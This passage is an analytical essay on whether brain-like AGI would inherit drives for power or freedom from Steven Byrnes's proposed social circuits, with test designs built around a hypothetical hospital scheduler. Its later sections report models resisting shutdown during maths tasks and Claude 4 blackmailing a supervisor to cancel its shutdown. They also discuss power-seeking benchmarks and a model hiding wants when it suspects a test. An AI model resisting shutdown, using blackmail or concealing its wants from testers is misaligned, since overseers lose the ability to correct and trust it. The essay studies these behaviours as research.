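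It also matters whether the other person is thinking about you. When Zoe looks you in the eye, you become sensitive to her feelings while she is thinking about you, so you learn to want her to be pleased with you. Byrnes therefore expects a single circuit to produce both compassion and the wish for admiration. *Social drives 1* (2025) divides the circuit's output into four kinds of reward. The table shows how these rewards would work in a hospital scheduler with a full human version of the circuit.

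| | The head of surgery is thinking about her holiday | The head of surgery is thinking about the scheduler |
|---|---|---|
| **The scheduler treats her as a friend** | Sympathy Reward: it likes her to enjoy the holiday | Approval Reward: it likes her to admire its plan |
| **The scheduler treats her as an enemy** | Schadenfreude Reward: it likes the holiday to go badly | Provocation Reward: it likes its plan to infuriate her |

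People tend to start seeing those who make their lives worse as enemies. In his replies to readers of *Social drives 2*, Byrnes imagines two sisters whose parents will buy either pizza or sushi. Each sister's lobbying threatens to spoil the other's evening, and in an extreme case one becomes openly angry and wants to punish the other. Similarly, a scheduler with this circuit might come to see the head of surgery as an enemy after she had overruled it forty times. This view can also change very fast. *Social drives 1* suggests that someone who says Genghis Khan's killings were catastrophic, but that he was a talented leader, switches from seeing him as an enemy to seeing him as a friend within one sentence.

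Byrnes arrived at the circuit mostly by reasoning about what the brain would need, and he accepts that it might be wrong. He cites an experiment by Bartal and colleagues in which rats freed other rats from restraints only when they felt friendly towards them. That fits the friendly half of the circuit, but he found no evidence either way on whether rats go out of their way to spite rats they hate. As far as he knows, scientists have not yet identified the neurons that hold the friend-or-enemy setting.

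### Holding the setting positive

Programmers who put this circuit into an AGI could make the setting *s* always positive. The reward would then always have the same sign as the other person's feeling, so the circuit could never make someone's misery enjoyable. Byrnes calls this easy and obvious, and it would remove both Schadenfreude Reward and Provocation Reward.

A reader of *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* objected that the friendly and hostile halves probably have a common structure, and that a more capable system would increasingly resist attempts to separate them. Byrnes suspects instead that different groups of cells handle friends and enemies, even if they work in similar ways, though he thinks Sympathy Reward and Approval Reward come from one circuit that reacts to two kinds of everyday situation. The reader argued from a general picture of complex systems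 and didn't identify a mechanism, so the objection is a reason to test the edit rather than abandon it.

Even a successful edit would leave most of both drives in place. A landlord can be fond of his tenants and still insist they ask permission to hang a picture. A scheduler that treated everyone as a friend could still want to run the surgeons' lives, perhaps because it expected them to be happier under its rules. If it learned to dislike being overruled, it would keep that dislike, though it wouldn't want revenge on the head of surgery.

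The edit would also have drawbacks. Someone who cares about you can manipulate you by exploiting your concern for their feelings or by convincingly faking distress. An AGI that could never see anyone as an enemy might be an easy target for emotional blackmail. Anger also helps people enforce rules. In his replies on *Social drives 2*, Byrnes suggests that people learn to read anger at a cheat as a sign that someone values honesty. They may then get angry at cheats partly to win the approval of honest people. An AGI without anger would have to show its commitment to honesty in some other way.

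The friend-or-enemy setting may affect more than these rewards. Byrnes guesses that it consists of two groups of neurons that inhibit each other, like the groups that signal hunger and fullness. The hunger neurons also raise pain tolerance, and the fullness neurons raise sex drive. A brain with its friend neurons permanently switched on might therefore change in ways unrelated to spite. Programmers could avoid this by copying only the effects they wanted, if they knew which other effects mattered.

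### The drive to feel feared

Byrnes thinks a separate circuit produces the drive to feel feared. It works like the friend-or-enemy circuit, but it detects fear or submission in the other person and turns it directly into a reward. He also considers calling it a "drive to receive submission", after the way a rat rolls onto its back in front of a stronger one. Evolution could easily have favoured such a drive, because an animal whose rivals submit gets first choice of food and mates without fighting.

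Of the circuits Byrnes proposes, the drive to feel feared is the closest to a drive for power over others. *Neuroscience of human social instincts* connects it with seeking dominance for its own sake, and connects the wish for admiration with seeking prestige. Byrnes sees basically no use for the drive to feel feared in making AGI safe. If he is right that it has its own circuit, programmers could install sympathy and the wish for approval without it.

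Leaving out the drive to feel feared would remove only one source of the wish for power. A film star who loves being admired may enjoy telling her staff what to do because she takes their obedience as admiration, even if she would hate to frighten them. A foreman may want to be in command so that things get done his way.

### Is there a circuit for the drive for freedom?

In *Social status part 2/2*, Byrnes denies that humans have an innate drive to lead as such. He thinks an "innate drive to be a leader" describes behaviour at the wrong level to be a plausible brain mechanism. In his view, wanting to lead is partly learned and partly a result of innate wishes to be liked and feared, which tend to make people seek the lead. He compares this to avoiding danger. We stay away from cliff edges both because we evolved a fear of heights and because we have learned that falls are painful. We avoid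 playing with loaded guns only because we have learned what they do, while many people avoid large harmless spiders only because of an innate reaction.

Byrnes doesn't apply this argument to the drive for freedom, but it is reasonable to infer that the same could be true of it.

1. Whatever an agent wants, it gets less of it when someone else decides against it.
2. An agent that learns from reward will therefore tend to dislike being overruled, as the hospital scheduler did when theatres stood empty.
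3. This dislike needs no circuit of its own, only other wants that people sometimes frustrate.
4. Programmers who tried to leave the drive for freedom out of the reward function would then find nothing to leave out. They could prevent the dislike only by removing the other wants or by changing what happens when someone overrules the AGI.

In that case, programmers could omit at least one circuit dedicated to the drive for power. The drive for freedom would be harder to leave out, because it would grow out of almost everything else the AGI wanted.

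The fourth step does leave programmers something to do. Since the dislike depends on what corrections lead to, the hospital could make sure the head of surgery's corrections improve the scheduler's results, for example by having her correct only clear mistakes at first. The scheduler might then never learn to dislike correction. This would help only while her corrections improved its results, but the hospital also needs her to be able to overrule the scheduler when doing so would make its results worse.

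The by-product explanation could be wrong, because Byrnes's reasons for thinking that the wish for admiration is innate may also apply to the wish for freedom. He points out that children crave admiration from a very young age, even when it makes no difference to their lives. Toddlers also insist on putting on their own shoes when it would be quicker to let someone help. Adults, he says, crave admiration with no practical value, and would be more excited to hear that Tom Hanks thinks highly of them than that a useful official does. Some players in economic experiments also gave up money to keep a decision that earned them nothing extra, though they may have been paying for power as well as freedom. Byrnes expects innate drives to vary a lot between people, as sensitivity to pain does, whereas nearly everyone learns useful habits such as scratching an itch with their fingernails. The personality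 research shows that the wish for independence varies a great deal.

These parallels suggest that something innate contributes to the drive for freedom. But a toddler may just enjoy doing up the straps, and people who differ in how strongly they want other things will also differ in how much they mind interference.

If there is an innate contribution, it may be cruder than a wish for independence. One candidate is a circuit that makes animals struggle when something holds them down, though it would respond only to physical restraint, not to restrictions such as a clause in a lease. Another possibility follows from the drive to feel feared that Byrnes proposes. He assumes that a signal in the Steering Subsystem makes people submissive or makes them want to flee. If this signal is unpleasant, people have an innate reason to dislike anyone who can make them give way. Programmers could leave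 this signal out of the scheduler, which would then no longer mind being frightened into obedience but could still learn to mind having its plans changed.

Byrnes's remarks don't settle the question. He counts teenage rebellion as an instinct, which suggests that it has some innate basis, but not necessarily its own circuit. His views are also changing. *Social status part 2/2* partly relies on his earlier *Valence & Liking / Admiring*. In June 2026 he added a notice to that post that it was probably no longer worth reading, and recommended the *Social drives* posts instead.

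### Pride

Approval Reward is harder to leave out than spite, because it produces the pride that Byrnes relies on to keep sympathy from turning ruthless. But people who take pride in themselves usually dislike it when others look down on them.

The circuit gives positive Approval Reward when the head of surgery thinks well of the scheduler, and negative reward when she calls it a stupid machine in front of the nurses, because she is then displeased while thinking about it. The scheduler would therefore come to dislike contempt even without a circuit for resentment. It might then want a position in which nobody could treat it with contempt, and independence from her would be one way to get it. If this inference from Byrnes's account is right, an AGI would have something like Kolodny's objection to being anyone's inferior.

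The head of surgery's opinion would probably matter more to the scheduler than most people's, since few people would have more influence over its future than someone who could switch it off. Byrnes now thinks that we want admiration from anyone with whom a lot seems to be at stake, so a boss's approval matters even if we like her only mildly. He used to think that we want it mainly from people we admire.

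In replies to readers, Byrnes guesses, with low confidence, that an unusually strong reaction to attention lies behind narcissistic personality disorder. He notes that people with the disorder don't always think they are special, but feel terrible when they don't. If he is right, turning up Approval Reward to make an AGI more honorable could also make it touchier.

Programmers could reduce the problem by fixing the friend-or-enemy setting at "friend". The scheduler might then feel hurt by an insult but wouldn't enjoy retaliating, so it would have more reason to try to earn her respect. Programmers could also choose whose approval counts. Byrnes suggests using software that recognises people on video to decide whom the AGI admires, a control he notes parents don't have over their teenagers. If the scheduler admired people who took correction gracefully, it might become proud of doing the same,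 or it might learn only to look graceful when those people were watching.

In Byrnes's account, sympathy and the wish for approval come from one circuit, so programmers can't keep sympathy and delete the part that produces the wish for approval. They may be able to change the balance between the two. Byrnes imagines Phoebe, who hardly reacts to a voice in the distance but reacts strongly when someone looks her in the eye. Her circuit is active mostly when other people are thinking about her, so she grows up wanting admiration more than she feels compassion. An AGI that spent most of its time watching people who didn't know it was there would get the opposite balance. But programmers who removed nearly all of the wish for approval would also lose most of the pride, which was their reason for including it.

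### Would an AGI without the drive respect our freedom?

Byrnes also worries that leaving out a major human emotion could interfere with the mechanism behind compassion. In his circuit, the AGI detects other people's feelings using predictors trained on its own. If it has never felt spite, it has no predictor trained to recognise spite, and the circuit may not register it in others.

The same could apply to the dislike of control. Suppose a hospital lets the scheduler set a nurse's working hours, and it changes them six times in a month. She resents this. A scheduler that had never minded being managed might have no innate reaction to her resentment in particular. It could still learn from complaints, resignations and novels that people hate this sort of treatment, and so predict that she will resign. But that understanding wouldn't by itself make the prediction unwelcome.

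The problem may be less serious than it sounds, because Sympathy Reward responds to displeasure in general. If the nurse is miserable, a scheduler that has been displeased about other things could register her misery without having felt her kind of resentment. Cases where people don't feel bad are harder. Byrnes says his framework implies that social instincts can respond directly only to what someone seems to be feeling, not to what they see or think. A sympathetic observer would therefore have nothing to feel sorry about if a slave were contented and had a kindly master. Sympathy Reward might not lead an AGI to object at all to unused power over people, including its own power over us.

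Misdirected sympathy can also make this worse. *Social drives 1* notes that people often want others to be in situations they themselves would like, forgetting that others may have different tastes. An AGI that was happy to have its days planned for it might assume we would be too, and choose our jobs, meals and friends with the best of intentions. Sympathy Reward gives people some motive to treat others this way even against their stated wishes, for example by slipping a magical antidepressant into an unhappy friend's drink. Byrnes thinks Approval Reward usually prevents this.

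Giving an AGI a drive for freedom wouldn't reliably make it value other people's freedom, though. It might value only its own, as slave-owning Romans did. On Byrnes's account, people respect others' wishes out of pride and because of norms they have made their own. A nonreligious nurse can fetch a dying patient's prayer book because she takes pride in respecting what patients want. Likewise, an AGI scheduler could care about nurses' control over their own lives without wanting such control itself. It would have to learn this from people it admired, and it couldn't use its own feelings to check whether it had understood them.

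The worry about empathy is weaker if the by-product argument is right. If the drive for freedom grows out of having other wants frustrated, programmers can't easily remove a scheduler's dislike of control. But a scheduler with any wants will know what frustration is like, which gives it some basis for recognising our dislike of control. If the drive has its own circuit, programmers can leave it out, but the scheduler is then more likely to lack empathy with our wish for freedom.

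Byrnes suggests three workarounds for a missing emotion, which he discusses mainly in connection with spite.

- **Keep it very weak.** The AGI would feel just enough of the emotion to recognise it in others. For the drive for freedom, this would mean a scheduler with a slight dislike of the off-switch, which is less reassuring than one with none.
- **Include it only during training.** The predictors could learn from the emotion before programmers removed it. The AGI might meanwhile learn desires based on it, and these would fade only if the AGI kept meeting situations in which they no longer predicted reward.
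- **Leave it out and recognise it by another method.** The AGI could watch a great many videos of people and form its own concepts of their feelings. Programmers would then look inside it for the concept of resentment, label it, and connect it to the reward function.

Byrnes currently leans towards labelling concepts, at least as a way to give an AGI a grasp of human emotions in general. He has a low opinion of writing such concepts by hand, because the hard part is connecting an emotion such as resentment to everything that can cause it or show it, and an AGI would have to learn those connections. But labelling has a problem whether or not programmers keep updating the labels. If they keep correcting the AGI with new labels, new technology will eventually create situations in which the labels no longer match what the programmers meant. If they stop, the AGI's understanding of the world will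 go on changing until the old labels mean something else. Byrnes finds both outcomes intuitively unacceptable, but thinks he will probably have to accept the first.

He calls the whole question "a bit of a mess". He thinks compassion and spite can be separated, with side effects that may have workarounds, but warns that in other social instincts the good and bad parts may be "profoundly inextricable". Pride may be one of these instincts. The scheduler that would be ashamed to falsify a patient's record might, for the same reason, be unable to bear the head of surgery's contempt.

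## How could one tell which drive an AI system has?

Suppose the hospital's programmers have left the drive to feel feared out of the scheduler's reward function and have tried to keep the scheduler from learning to dislike correction. They can't check whether they succeeded by reading the source code, because wants that the scheduler has learned, or has only as a means to something else, don't appear there.

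Watching the scheduler work may not tell the hospital which drive it has either, because resistance can come from either drive, from wanting to get more operations done, or from confusion. Suppose the head of surgery moves a hip operation from Thursday to Friday, and on Thursday morning the patient is still on the list. The scheduler may be resisting her, or the hospital may also have told it never to leave a theatre empty and not said which instruction takes priority. Likewise, if it takes over the pharmacy's ordering system, it may want control, or it may have misunderstood a request to "sort out the pharmacy".

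Real incidents are just as hard to interpret. METR (2026), which evaluates AI systems, reported in August that the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face, an outside company, seemed mainly to want to understand how a test scored them.

### Three offers

The experiments in which people paid for a decision right, or for a say over a stranger's earnings, suggest a better method. The programmers can offer the scheduler independence, influence and success at its task separately, and see what it gives up for each. They would do this in a simulated hospital to protect patients. Suppose the scheduler can complete about 400 operations in a simulated month. Its reward function counts these operations, and it has to give some of them up to get anything else it wants.

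To offer independence without influence, the programmers need a decision that concerns only the scheduler. Every night it checks its own records for errors, in an order that the head of surgery chooses. The order makes no difference to patients or staff. The programmers let the scheduler give something up in return for choosing the order itself, after which the head of surgery can no longer change it. A scheduler with a drive for freedom should be willing to make this trade. One with only a drive for power has no reason to, because choosing the order gives it no power over anyone else.

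To offer the scheduler influence over others without more independence, they let it buy the right to assign the surgeons' lockers. The head of surgery keeps all her powers over the scheduler, and the locker assignments don't affect operations. Now a scheduler with a drive for power should buy the right, and one with only a drive for freedom shouldn't.

The last offer improves task success but gives the scheduler neither freedom from control nor power over others. Another program will plan Thursday and complete more operations than the scheduler could, but the scheduler must follow that program's plan and can't direct the surgeons that day. If the scheduler wants only completed operations, it should accept for a gain of even one operation. With either drive, it would require a larger gain.

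The table shows what different schedulers should do if those that want independence value it as much as three operations, and those that want command over surgeons value it as much as two. The numbers are made up, and the real values would probably vary between offers.

| What the scheduler wants besides operations | Choosing the order of its own checks | Assigning surgeons' lockers | Handing over Thursday |
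|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Pays nothing | Pays nothing | Accepts for one extra operation |
| Freedom | Pays up to 3 | Pays nothing | Wants more than 3 extra |
| Power | Pays nothing | Pays up to 2 | Wants more than 2 extra |
| Both | Pays up to 3 | Pays up to 2 | Wants more than 5 extra |

A scheduler might also give up nothing for either the checks or the lockers and still refuse to hand over Thursday. Its reason would then be one the programmers hadn't thought of, perhaps pride in its own plans or doubt about the other program's forecast.

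The checks and the lockers are useful for testing because neither affects the number of operations. If independence led to more operations, the scheduler might want it for that reason. The programmers can test for this by changing the simulation so that the order of the checks does affect operations. If the scheduler gives something up for independence only after that change, it wants independence as a means. They can also replace the surgeons' lockers with shelves in a store cupboard. A scheduler that gives up as much to control the shelves as to control the lockers probably likes having options, not power over people.

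Two further variations would test ideas from earlier sections. Lammers and colleagues studied what satisfies people's desire for power, and the hospital can study the same question in the scheduler. If the scheduler gives something up for a say over the technicians who maintain it, then loses interest once the hospital guarantees that they can't alter it, it probably wanted the say for protection, like Hobbes's farmer. The other variation tests for the stronger form of the drive for freedom. In a simulation, the head of surgery keeps her right to change the order of the checks but plainly will never use it, and the programmers see whether the scheduler still gives something up to remove that right.

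### What counts as a price

The result is informative only if the scheduler cares about what it gives up. If the hospital charged it in points it had no use for, it could buy everything on offer without wanting any of it. The simplest check is to charge more, since a scheduler that cares about what it gives up should then buy less.

Some language models don't adjust their stated choices to the price. In *Validity Without Ground Truth* (2026), models advised a person on whether to vote for a tax that would benefit a watershed. Claude Haiku 4.5 recommended a yes vote in all 600 of its first-round answers, even when the tax was $3,000 a year for five years and the person earned $75,000. At $3,000, yes votes fell to 0% for Claude Sonnet 5 and 8% for GPT-5.6 Terra. But the money was imaginary and wasn't the models' own. A model that claims it would give up a great deal for independence may likewise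 be giving up nothing real.

How much the system will give up also matters. A scheduler that gives up one operation in 400 to assign lockers has a much weaker drive to assign them than one that gives up 40, and the programmers would need to run tests with many different numbers of operations at stake to tell the two apart.

The test is also better at showing that the scheduler has a want than at showing that it lacks one. If the scheduler suspects a test and expects the programmers to remove any want they find, it has a reason to buy nothing. The programmers could make the simulation more realistic, but they couldn't be sure that the scheduler believed it was real.

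### Asking language models about their values

Researchers have mostly used the easier method of giving language models questionnaires made for people. *Knowing But Not Doing* (Huang, Qin and colleagues, 2026) tested ten American and Chinese models on Schwartz's values. Self-direction ranked near the top in the models' answers and power near the bottom, much as in people's answers.

The low score for power is common. *Value Portrait* (2025), which used realistic user questions instead of a standard questionnaire, reports it for most of 44 models, and *Large Language Model Psychometrics* (2025), a review, also describes models as opposing power. The results for self-direction are less consistent. The review lists conformity and security among the models' priorities, but most of the models Huang and colleagues tested gave little weight to either.

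A high score for self-direction wouldn't show a drive for freedom. *AI and My Values* (2026) reproduces some items from a revised version of the questionnaire. One item for power describes a woman who thinks it important "that people do what she says they should", which is close to the drive for power. The items on independent thought describe a woman who wants to form her own views, but a scheduler could form its own view of every patient and still be content to let the head of surgery decide. Schwartz's self-direction also covers action, and questions about action presumably come closer to the drive for freedom.

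Models' questionnaire answers are also a poor guide to their choices. Huang and colleagues built 3,000 dilemmas from Reddit posts and offered the models actions that expressed different values. In one, a separated father plans to take his three-year-old to his new partner's house without consulting the mother. She could insist on having a say in all such plans, or propose a meeting to clarify what the parents had agreed. The correlation between the models' questionnaire scores and their choices was only 0.32. For 47 people it was 0.41, which is not much higher. When the instructions were reworded, the models' questionnaire scores varied by an average of 9.3%, compared with 2.5% for their choices.

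A model may give power a low score on a questionnaire partly because it recognises a question about power and has learned the approved answer. Song, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior*, measured how likely eight open-weight models were to give prepared replies to real users' questions. Earlier research had linked the replies to particular values. Two versions of a questionnaire ranked a model's values similarly, with an average correlation of 0.74, but the rankings from the questionnaires and the replies correlated at only about 0.3. Power ranked higher in the replies than in the longer questionnaire for all eight models. The models could usually identify the value behind a questionnaire item, but hardly ever the value behind a reply.

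This doesn't show that the models secretly want power. Preferring one prepared reply over another is very different from giving something up to gain command, and the researchers used only one set of replies.

In *Do LLMs Have Values?*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) put 150,000 queries to each of 106 models. The answers swung with small changes in wording but stayed around a stable centre. Most of the larger commercial models were closest to a group of people who score high on power, self-direction and stimulation. These models also lay outside the normal human range, so they may not resemble this group in every respect, but the result fits badly with the low score for power that models usually get. Evidently, models can give stable answers to one survey and different stable answers to another.

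Choices seem more informative. In *Will AI Tell Lies to Save Sick Children?*, Chiu, Wang and colleagues (2025) inferred models' priorities from their choices in dilemmas that set one value against another. These priorities helped predict risky behaviour in a separate set of tests, and even an innocent-looking value such as care was predictive.

*Probing the Preferences of a Language Model* (Tagliabue and Dung, 2025) describes the experiment most similar to the three offers. The researchers asked several of Anthropic's Claude models what they most liked to talk about, then let them explore a virtual building with four rooms. The rooms contained letters about the model's favourite topics, coding problems, repetitive tasks and criticism of the model. Later the researchers attached costs and rewards to the rooms. The models' choices matched their stated preferences fairly well, though more closely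 for some models than others. The models also completed a wellbeing questionnaire that covered autonomy, but their answers changed when the researchers reworded the questions without changing the meaning.

The rooms differed in topic but not in control, so the experiment isn't direct evidence about either drive. But the same building could include a room where nobody can interrupt the model and another where it gives orders to other agents. The model should have to give something up to enter, because what it does when it is simply given independence reveals little about how much it wants independence. *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?* (2025) reports that agents running on GPT-5 and o3 set themselves projects in all six of their runs, and those running on Opus turned to philosophy in all three of theirs. The agents might have done the same under supervision.

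### Tests of shutdown and power-seeking

In 2025 Palisade Research, an organisation that studies dangerous behaviour in AI, reported that some language models interfered with attempts to shut them down. *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, by the philosopher David Thorstad (2026), describes the fuller version of the study, by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues, in which thirteen models worked through a list of maths problems. Partway through, the models learned that asking for the next problem would shut them down. The three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted in 88% to 95% of runs.

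An instruction to allow the shutdown reduced this to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Adding that the models should comply even if doing so interfered with their task left Grok 4 at 67%. Grok 4's rate fell to 2% when the instruction gave shutdown priority over everything else.

Researchers at Google DeepMind suspected that the models were confused about which instruction mattered more. They ran a similar test 1,000 times on Gemini 2.5 Pro, counting a run as compliant only if the model went straight on to the shutdown. Gemini complied in 7% of runs, and in 84% when the researchers told it beforehand to allow a shutdown. When they explained that shutdown took precedence over the maths, and how to allow it, Gemini complied every time, even when they added that they would wipe it and replace it with a newer model. Thorstad reports that the clearer instructions removed the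 resistance in all three models the team tested. The models also complied every time when the request came after they had submitted their answers.

This last result is the most useful for telling motives apart. A model that disliked shutdown for its own sake should have resisted at least sometimes once the maths was done. So the results are good evidence against a strong drive for survival or independence in these models, but they can't rule out a weak one that clear instructions override.

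The reanalysis also does not make the original behaviour harmless. A model that resists shutdown to finish its maths behaves much like Russell's coffee robot, which resists being switched off because it could not then fetch the coffee. Clear instructions can settle such conflicts only when an operator has foreseen them.

Thorstad doubts that we can learn much about catastrophes from the tests. The models were solving harmless maths problems, the study used a single task, and most of the resistance that remained under clearer instructions came from Grok 4. These are reasonable objections to using the tests to predict how future systems will behave, but not to the finding that some models put a task ahead of a shutdown.

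The assigned task is a less obvious explanation for the models' behavior in an experiment by Anthropic, the company that makes Claude. In Thorstad's summary, Claude 4 read in fictional emails that a supervisor planned to shut it down at 5 p.m. and was having an affair. It threatened to reveal the affair unless he cancelled the shutdown. In another version, the models had no explicit goal and the replacement system had the same priorities as the old one, but most models still resorted to blackmail. Anthropic's researchers couldn't tell how much of this came from a desire for self-preservation, faulty reasoning, or suspicion of the set-up.

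Broader tests for power-seeking often don't separate the two drives. *SysAdmin* (Azarm, Wei and Nambiar, 2026) had seven models administer a computer system in 2,800 tasks that they could complete without taking any extra control. The estimated rate of power-seeking ranged from 0 to about 5%, depending on the model. As a check, the researchers told models to seek power, and their method detected every case. But they counted resisting shutdown, increasing one's autonomy and hoarding resources all as power-seeking, so a model that resisted shutdown only because it wanted to be left alone would have been counted too.

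They put a model's resistance to having its goals changed in a separate category from power-seeking, and found it more pronounced. We would expect this from a drive for freedom, but a model that only wanted to achieve its current goal would resist too. A single rate of power-seeking is therefore weak evidence of which drive a model has.

*Human Values Matter* (2026) draws a more useful distinction, using a simulated community of AI agents. It classes an attack as power-seeking if the attacker already has enough resources, and as self-preservation if the attacker needs them to survive. Wanting to survive isn't the same as wanting independence, but testers could adapt the rule. A scheduler that seizes control of a pharmacy that is obstructing it might want only freedom, or only the pharmacy's anaesthetics. If it does so when everything is running well and nobody can interfere with it, a drive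 for power becomes more likely.

### From language models to brain-like AGI

These results carry over only weakly to a brain-like AGI, because language models learn mostly from what people write. Huang and colleagues found that the average questionnaire scores of models and people correlated at 0.91, and their average choices in dilemmas at 0.99. A model that gives power a low score may be reproducing how people talk about themselves. If a brain-like AGI's reward function gave it reward whenever surgeons submitted to it, it would come to like their submission, even if people write modestly about power.

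The shutdown results have a similar limitation. People have written many stories about machines that fight for survival, and a language model could resist shutdown partly because it is imitating them. The DeepMind team's remedy also depended on the models' strong tendency, instilled by their developers' training, to follow clear instructions. A brain-like scheduler that had learned over months to hate being overruled might not change its mind because of a clearer instruction, which might only make it more aware of what it was about to lose.

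Instrumental reasoning is more likely to carry over, since it needs only a goal and the ability to plan. The three offers would also work on a brain-like AGI, and choosing what it would have to give up might be easier. Nobody is sure what a language model would mind losing, but the programmers of a brain-like AGI would know what its reward function rewards. They would still have to check that it had learned to want those things.

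The programmers could also run an experiment that psychologists can't run on people. They could train two groups of schedulers that differed only in whether the reward function included the drive to feel feared, then make the same three offers to both. Each group would need several schedulers, since two that started out identical could still learn different things. If only the schedulers with the drive gave something up to assign lockers, the programmers would have good evidence that leaving it out had worked. If both groups gave up equal amounts to choose the order of their own checks, the wish for independence must have come from something other than that drive.
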